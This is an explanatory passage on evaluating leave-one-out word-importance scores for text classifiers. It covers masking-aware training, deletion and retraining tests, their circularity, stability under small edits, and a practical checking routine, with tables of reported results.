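In August 2026, a team at Guide Labs went further and made training on altered inputs part of the definition of a faithful explanation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define a token's importance as the logit of the model's output on the full text minus the logit with that token replaced by a symbol for absence. This is a leave-one-out score measured in logits. (A single logit is not a log-odds. If every logit falls by 2, the probabilities stay the same, but the score is 2.)

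One definition of faithfulness sets two conditions. "Agreement" means that the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input. "Validity" means that the model's training covered the altered inputs. By this standard, mask-based scores from a model that was never trained on masks are not faithful, even if they look sensible.

Training the classifier on masked text satisfies validity but not necessarily agreement. For redundant words such as "superb" and "wonderful", the sum of their leave-one-out scores would still badly underestimate the effect of masking both.

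Unlike most chatbots, Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, is trained to restore missing tokens in texts where anywhere from none to all of the tokens are masked. It therefore learns to treat a mask as a position that holds no information.

After training on about 1.35 trillion tokens, the model came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The model also has a layer that links outputs to human-readable concepts, and this layer's overhead did not grow with scale. These results suggest that a general language model can be familiar with masks and still be competitive, but they don't measure the accuracy of its leave-one-out scores. If such a model is fine-tuned into a classifier, it may forget masks, as RoBERTa did, unless the fine-tuning data also includes them.

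### Whose decisions do the scores explain?

Retraining produces a different classifier. If a bank wants to explain why its software rejected an applicant last year, scores from a version retrained this year describe the wrong software. The two versions can be equally accurate and still rely on different words. The retrained version's scores are useless for this purpose if it gives the applicant's file a different label, and at most a hint about the original if it gives the same one.

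The objection doesn't apply to a classifier that isn't in use yet. Developers can include masks in its training from the start, then deploy the same model that they explain. Hase and colleagues, and Madsen and colleagues in their 2024 paper, insist on using the same model for both. Hase and colleagues reject EVAL-X, a proposal to train a second model just for judging explanations, because the second model may not behave like the first. For a new system whose decisions people may want to challenge, an average loss of 0.7 points of accuracy seems acceptable.

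MCal only partly avoids the objection. It leaves the original network unchanged, but the corrected classifier is a new function of the input. If the correction applies only to the shortened texts, the disputed decision is unchanged, but each score compares the outputs of two different functions. If the correction also applies to the full text, the explained output may differ from the one the bank acted on.

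### When the model can only be queried

Users who can only send texts to a hosted model can't retrain it. They can still fit MCal or subtract the median score if the service returns logits or probabilities for every class, but not if it returns only labels.

With an instruction-following model, the prompt can also explain the missing words. Madsen and colleagues suggest telling the model that the text may contain redacted passages and how these are marked. The same notice has to accompany the full text, or the score will include its effect. The scores then explain the decision made with the notice present, so it is worth checking that the model still gives the full text its original label. Madsen and colleagues offer the notice as an idea for future work, so plain deletion remains the better default for decoder models.

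## How to test whether the scores are right

Nobody can look up a word's true importance to a neural classifier, so researchers test scores indirectly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), an overview of methods that score each part of an input, notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent. The same scores can therefore pass one test and fail another.

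### Deleting words in order of importance

The most common tests remove words in the order of their scores and run the classifier again. Two of them come from *ERASER* (2019), a collection of text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label:

- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top k words)
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top k words)

A good ranking should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the top words takes away the classifier's evidence, and low sufficiency, because the top words alone should be enough for the prediction. Researchers usually average both measures over several values of k. Hase and colleagues, for example, remove or keep 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens.

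A deletion curve shows the classifier's output after each deletion. A steeper fall leaves a smaller area under the curve, so a smaller area is better. Some papers instead report the average drop, called the "area over the perturbation curve", for which a larger value is better.

The made-up classifier with "great" and "dull" gave a review containing both words a probability of 0.769. If we sort the words by signed score, "great" comes first and a neutral word such as "film" comes second. If we sort them by absolute value, "dull" comes second instead.

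| Top two words | Comprehensiveness, k = 1 | Comprehensiveness, k = 2 | Average | Average sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great", "film" | 0.554 | 0.554 | 0.554 | −0.169 |
| "great", "dull" | 0.554 | 0.219 | 0.387 | −0.084 |

The first ranking scores better on both measures, although the second correctly contains the only two words the classifier uses. Deleting "dull" raises the probability again, which counts against the second ranking. These tests therefore favor lists of words that support the class, and should be used only with signed scores. The negative sufficiency means that the classifier gives the class a higher probability for "great" alone than for the whole review.

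The two names are easy to confuse. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes sufficiency in words as the effect of removing the top tokens, but its formula follows the usual definition and keeps only those tokens. A fair comparison also deletes the same number of words for each ranking. A rule that deletes every word scoring above 0.1 might remove ten words for one method and two for another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that deletion tests can be unfair to some methods when the amount of lost information differs, and proposes a correction.

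### A test that deletes words favours a method that deletes words

Leave-one-out has a built-in advantage in these tests because no ranking can beat it when the test deletes a single word. The advantage shrinks as the test deletes more words, but it doesn't necessarily disappear.

Pham and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing leave-one-out by deletion with marginalisation, which averages over BERT's substitutes for the word. One test deleted the top-ranked tokens one at a time until 20% of the tokens were gone. The other replaced those tokens with BERT's most likely suggestions. The table shows the area under the curve, where lower is better.

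| Texts and test | Scores from deletion | Scores from marginalisation |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, test deletes words | 0.4241 | 0.4732 |
| SST-2, test fills gaps with BERT | 0.5065 | 0.4922 |
| e-SNLI, test deletes words | 0.2506 | 0.3912 |
| e-SNLI, test fills gaps with BERT | 0.3328 | 0.2816 |

Each method scores best on the test that removes or replaces words in a similar way. The ranking also reversed between tests on SST-2 when RoBERTa supplied the substitutes. Kim and colleagues reported that marginalisation was better, but they used only the BERT-filled test and compared marginalisation with padding and unknown symbols, not with deletion.

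The reversal alone doesn't show which test is right. The BERT-filled test uses more natural texts, which is an argument for it, but BERT often puts back the word that the test has just removed. If a ranking correctly places "stepping" first in "a good stepping stone", BERT restores the word, the output stays the same, and the ranking gets no credit. Marginalisation gives such words low scores, so the test doesn't penalise it in this way.

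Other tests are circular in the same way. One checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the output on the full text and the output on an empty one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that all methods with this property pass by construction. Shapley values have it, so the test can't show whether they describe the classifier well. Another test changes each word separately and checks whether words with higher scores have larger effects. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) worry that this only validates one explanation with another. The worry is fully justified for leave-one-out, because the test would compare its scores with themselves.

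Deletion tests are still standard. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares several methods, including occlusion, on six language models, and three of its four measures are deletion tests: deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These tests are useful for comparing two methods when neither removes words the way the test does. For leave-one-out, the simplest precaution is to score the words with one replacement rule and test them with another.

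### Beating the test by searching

Hase and colleagues also found that a method can score well on these measures without any theory of what makes a token important. Their random search draws random sets of tokens, computes the sufficiency of each, and keeps the best. With the same number of model passes as LIME, usually 1,000, it had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons. On SNLI's sentence pairs, sufficiency was 20.0 points for LIME and −1.5 for random search (lower is better).

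Random search found sets of words that happen to keep the classifier's confidence high, much like the "did" that remained of Feng and colleagues' question about Tesla. The classifier didn't necessarily rely on those words in the full text. A search that uses the test to pick words should do well on that test, for the same reason that leave-one-out does well when the test deletes one word.

Training the classifiers on shortened texts made the results worse. Random search's comprehensiveness fell on all five datasets, by as much as 24.2 points on BoolQ, from 55.8 to 31.6. Its sufficiency rose from −1.5 to 15.4 on SNLI but changed little on the other datasets. Hase and colleagues again attribute the difference to ordinary classifiers' confidence being erratic when they are given unfamiliar texts. Because the same measure can give very different values for two classifiers with similar accuracy,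 a high value does not by itself show that an explanation is good.

### Retraining on the shortened texts

Hooker and colleagues designed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", to keep unfamiliar inputs out of the result. For text it works as follows:

1. Score the words of every text in the training and test sets.
2. Remove the top 10% of words from each text, or some other share.
3. Train new classifiers on the shortened training texts.
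4. Measure their accuracy on the shortened test texts. The lower it is, the more useful information the removed words contained.

The new classifiers were trained on shortened texts, so a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information. Pham and colleagues ran this test on SST-2 and trained five classifiers for each setting. They also ran a version in which BERT replaced the removed words. Accuracy on the unaltered texts was 92.62%.

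| Test and share removed | Deletion | Marginalisation | Random words | p-value, deletion against marginalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR, 10% | 74.59 | 76.22 | 89.22 | 0.037 |
| ROAR, 20% | 68.94 | 70.07 | 87.75 | 0.174 |
| ROAR, 30% | 67.89 | 66.54 | 85.62 | 0.197 |
| ROAR with BERT, 10% | 76.79 | 77.36 | 89.38 | 0.267 |
| ROAR with BERT, 20% | 71.95 | 71.56 | 88.23 | 0.631 |
| ROAR with BERT, 30% | 67.62 | 67.68 | 85.21 | 0.925 |

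The firmest result in the table is that both methods are far better than random choice at finding words that matter for the label. The difference between the two methods is much less certain. Only one of the six comparisons has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and six independent comparisons of equally good methods would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time. Pham and colleagues are right to say they found no evidence that marginalisation is better, but the table doesn't establish that deletion is better either.

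ROAR has limits that more data wouldn't remove. It evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so a bank can't use it to check whether the scores for one rejected application are right. It also measures what new classifiers can learn from the remaining words, which may differ from what the original classifier used.

Redundant words can also make a faithful method look wrong. Suppose the method ranks "superb" first because the classifier relies on it. After "superb" is removed, a new classifier can learn to use "wonderful" instead, so accuracy stays high. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant inputs are gone. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) therefore recomputes the scores after each round of removal and retraining. Once the new classifier relies on "wonderful", a faithful method should rank that word highly, and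 the next round removes it. This version can still miss redundant words if it removes more than one token per round.

The pattern of removal can also reveal the label. When Pham and colleagues removed words by LIME's scores, accuracy rose from 75.5% with 10% of the words removed to 77.5% with 30% removed, even though removing more words can't add information about the film. A likely reason is that LIME removes the praise from positive reviews and the criticism from negative ones, so the new classifiers learn to treat leftover criticism as a sign of a positive review and leftover praise as a sign of a negative one. If so, a method that is very good at finding supporting words could do worse in this test than a mediocre one.

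### Human highlights and random weights

Pham and colleagues also compared the scores with words that people had marked as important. They turned each method's scores into highlights, using the cut-off that worked best for that method. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of highlighted words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the method highlighted.

| Texts | Deletion | Marginalisation |
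|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.534 | 0.519 |
| e-SNLI, words marked by at least two people | 0.544 | 0.524 |
| e-SNLI, words marked by all three | 0.521 | 0.457 |
| MultiRC | 0.232 | 0.093 |

Deletion agreed better than marginalisation with the words people marked on all three datasets. The gap was widest on MultiRC's long passages, where marginalisation highlighted 6% of the tokens, compared with 27% for deletion and 16% for people. One would expect this if BERT can guess most words in a long text. On SST, marginalisation was more precise than deletion but found fewer of the marked words.

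Agreement with people is evidence that an explanation is plausible more than that it is faithful. People often want to explain a classifier because they suspect it doesn't use the words a person would. If a sentiment classifier has learned to rely on a director's name, the correct explanation highlights the name and therefore agrees poorly with people's choices.

Their last test randomises the weights in the classifier's final layer and recomputes the scores. If the scores hardly change, they can't reflect what that layer learned. On SST-2, 71% of the deletion scores and 62% of the marginalisation scores changed sign. The average change in the size of a score was 0.46 for deletion and 0.31 for marginalisation. Results on e-SNLI followed the same pattern.

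This test can expose a bad method, but some bad methods pass it. A program that assigned scores at random would pass, because it would produce new scores each time and about half would change sign. A larger change isn't necessarily better, so the gap between 71% and 62% is weaker evidence than the words whose scores stayed at zero whatever the weights were.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* describes another control, in which no particular word or position in the training data predicts the class. If a method still ranks the first word of each text highest, the preference probably comes from the method. Developers can run a similar check by training a test copy of their classifier on shuffled labels.

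### Why these tests can't compare classifiers

The same measures don't work for deciding which of two classifiers is easier to explain, though people sometimes use them that way. Crothers and colleagues show why. They replaced tokens with the unknown symbol, most important first, until the predicted class changed, and recorded the share of tokens this took. They calculated "fidelity" as 100% minus the average share. Their importance scores came from integrated gradients rather than leave-one-out, but the problem is in the test.

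On a set of Wikipedia comments that may be toxic, a BERT and a RoBERTa classifier were almost equally accurate, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7, but their fidelity scores were 30.4 and 11.8, respectively. The RoBERTa classifier kept the same prediction on 86% of the comments no matter how many tokens were hidden, compared with 9% for BERT.

About 91% of the comments in this dataset are harmless, and hiding words in a harmless comment doesn't make it toxic. So RoBERTa's steadiness is arguably the better behaviour, but the measure penalises it. Crothers and colleagues propose calling what the test measures "sensitivity to iterative masking", which is more accurate than "interpretability".

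They also show that the output needn't fall steadily as more words are hidden. In the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", hiding the three most important words lowered the probability of "positive" from 99.1% to 71.7%. Hiding two more raised it to 94.8%, although only "words" was left besides the symbols. This ranking would therefore score quite differently on a test that stops after three words than on one that continues to five.

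Crothers and colleagues still consider such tests valid for comparing explanations of one classifier. Their objection applies to studies such as *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to examine how removing attention layers from language models affects the faithfulness of LIME and KernelSHAP. If these values change when a layer is removed, the explanations may have become more or less faithful, or the smaller model may just react differently to missing words.

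### Fluent rewrites for decoder models

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, test attribution methods without giving the classifier text with gaps. They hide the 10% of tokens that a method scores highest and have a second language model, the editor, fill the gaps so that the text fits another class. If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, they hide 20%, and so on up to 50%. The method that changes the prediction with the fewest hidden tokens counts as the most faithful.

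They first checked how unfamiliar the altered texts were to the classifier, a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. A text counted as unfamiliar if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences. The figures below are for film reviews and the instruction-following version of Gemma, with tokens chosen by leave-one-out.

| What happens to the chosen tokens | Texts that count as unfamiliar |
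|---|---|
| An editor rewrites them | 1.3 to 10.9%, depending on the editor |
| Deletion | 32.8% |
| Blocked attention | 62.6% |
| Mask symbol | 93.3% |
| Unknown symbol | 97.3% |

These figures support deleting tokens over replacing them with the mask symbol for decoder models, but they come from removing 10 to 50% of the tokens, far more than leave-one-out removes. For a version of Gemma trained on the task, no more than 2.3% of the texts counted as unfamiliar under any rule. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this to mean that such models tolerate gaps better. It could also mean that the test for unfamiliar texts no longer works after this training, since it relies on the model's general ability to recognize normal language.

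The next table gives the average share of tokens that an editor had to change, across the three editors. Leave-one-out replaced each token's vector with zeros and measured the predicted class's lead over the runner-up. The gradient method scores a token by how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in its vector.

| Model and texts | Leave-one-out | Gradient | KernelSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
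| Trained, short film reviews | 35.2 | 33.5 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Trained, long film reviews | 33.3 | 30.6 | 43.8 | 43.2 |
| Trained, news topics | 42.6 | 44.0 | 44.9 | 44.7 |
| Instruction-following, short film reviews | 41.1 | 41.2 | 43.7 | 44.6 |
| Instruction-following, long film reviews | 43.2 | 42.8 | 43.5 | 45.8 |
| Instruction-following, news topics | 43.3 | 44.5 | 42.9 | 43.1 |

Leave-one-out beats random choice by about ten points for the trained model on film reviews, and by two to four points in the next three rows. On news topics with the instruction-following model, no method consistently beat random choice. Texts whose label never changed count as 50, so the averages understate any difference between methods.

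KernelSHAP's failure is surprising because it found every interchangeable trigger in Delaunay's planted-rule test. Too few samples could explain the failure. The test it failed also partly measures where a text is easy to rewrite, because an editor can reverse a review by writing "not" in place of a word that had no effect on the original prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh add that the editor may exploit the classifier's shortcuts.

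### Do small edits change the top word?

A user who corrects a typo would expect the explanation to stay roughly the same. Zhang and colleagues tested this for leave-one-out in April 2026, with two encoder models (BERT and RoBERTa) and four decoder models. They took 200 texts from each of three datasets: short film reviews, long film reviews and news articles. They altered each text in six ways:

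- swapping neighbouring letters
- deleting letters
- replacing words with synonyms
- deleting words
- shuffling nearby words
- translating the text into German and back

With three levels of severity, this made 64,800 comparisons. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the top-ranked word changed.

| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate when the label stayed the same | Overlap of the top five words |
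|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

The decoder models' flip rate was on average 73% lower than the encoders'. The encoders kept the same label in at least 99% of cases, so their explanations changed far more often than their decisions. Zhang and colleagues report that auditors objected when correcting a typo changed the stated reason for a risk flag. LIME was less stable than leave-one-out, with a flip rate of 0.744 against 0.589 on 180 BERT examples.

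The comparison doesn't show whether the decoders are steadier because of their architecture or their size. The smallest decoder has more than fifty times as many parameters as RoBERTa, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two factors.

Their formula, as written, also raises doubts because it compares the position of the top word, not the word itself. If an edit deletes the third word of a review and the top word moves from tenth place to ninth, that counts as a flip. This could explain part of the encoders' flip rate of 0.834 after word deletions and 0.692 after shuffling, compared with about 0.03 after synonym replacement, which doesn't change word positions. It doesn't explain why translation into German and back also produced a rate of about 0.03, unless most texts came back nearly unchanged.

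The rule for ties, which picks the leftmost word, can also make explanations look too stable. If a very confident model returns the same rounded probability whichever word is missing, every word scores zero and the first word of the text ranks first, before and after the edit. The explanation then counts as perfectly stable, although its scores don't distinguish between words. Using only cases with an unchanged label doesn't remove this problem. The share of texts with a tie for first place would show how serious it is.

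Even a correct flip rate would need careful interpretation. The ranking should change if the edit deletes the top word. If "superb" scores 0.021 and "wonderful" 0.020, a trivial edit can swap them, and both rankings are right. Stability also doesn't prove faithfulness, as Zhang and colleagues stress, because an explanation can be wrong in the same way every time.

### A routine for checking scores

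Sun concludes that no single measure is enough for every task. For one text and one classifier, a few inexpensive checks reveal most of the errors that leave-one-out is prone to:

1. Score the top ten words again with a second replacement rule, such as deletion after the mask symbol for a BERT classifier. This takes ten runs.
2. Convert all the scores to a second scale, which takes no new runs and can reveal effects that saturation hides.
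3. Delete the top six words in pairs, which takes 15 runs, and look for interactions by comparing each joint effect with the sum of the two scores. Redundant words may not be among the top six, so add any words that a reader would expect to matter, and delete all of these together once.
4. If you can train the classifier, train it with three to five different seeds and compare the rankings. Words that rank highly under every seed reflect the data or the type of model. The others may still be right for the version in use, but they say little about what a retrained version would do.
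5. Plant a word with a known effect. In a prompted model, a rule in the instructions can do this, as in Delaunay's test. For a trained classifier, add a meaningless word to some training texts of one class and train a test copy.

If inserting "velvet" into a review raises the probability of "positive" by 0.60, deleting it lowers the probability by 0.60, so leave-one-out by deletion must give it that score. A single planted word therefore tests the software, for example whether it tracks the right class and the right word, and it tests other replacement rules. One can test the method itself by planting two words that are each sufficient for the prediction and checking whether both still get high scores.

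For a text of 100 words, the first three checks add about 26 runs to the original 101. These checks apply to one text at a time. Someone choosing between methods for a whole dataset should also run a deletion test with a replacement rule that none of the methods uses, and compare the results with those from random rankings.

A report that includes leave-one-out scores should state the model version, the class, the probability on the full text, the unit, the replacement rule and the scale. For a prompted model, it should also give the prompt and explain how the label probabilities were combined. It should list the words whose rank changed under the second rule and the pairs that interact. If it quotes comprehensiveness or a similar figure, it should also state how the test removed words, how many it removed, and what a random ranking achieved on the same texts.
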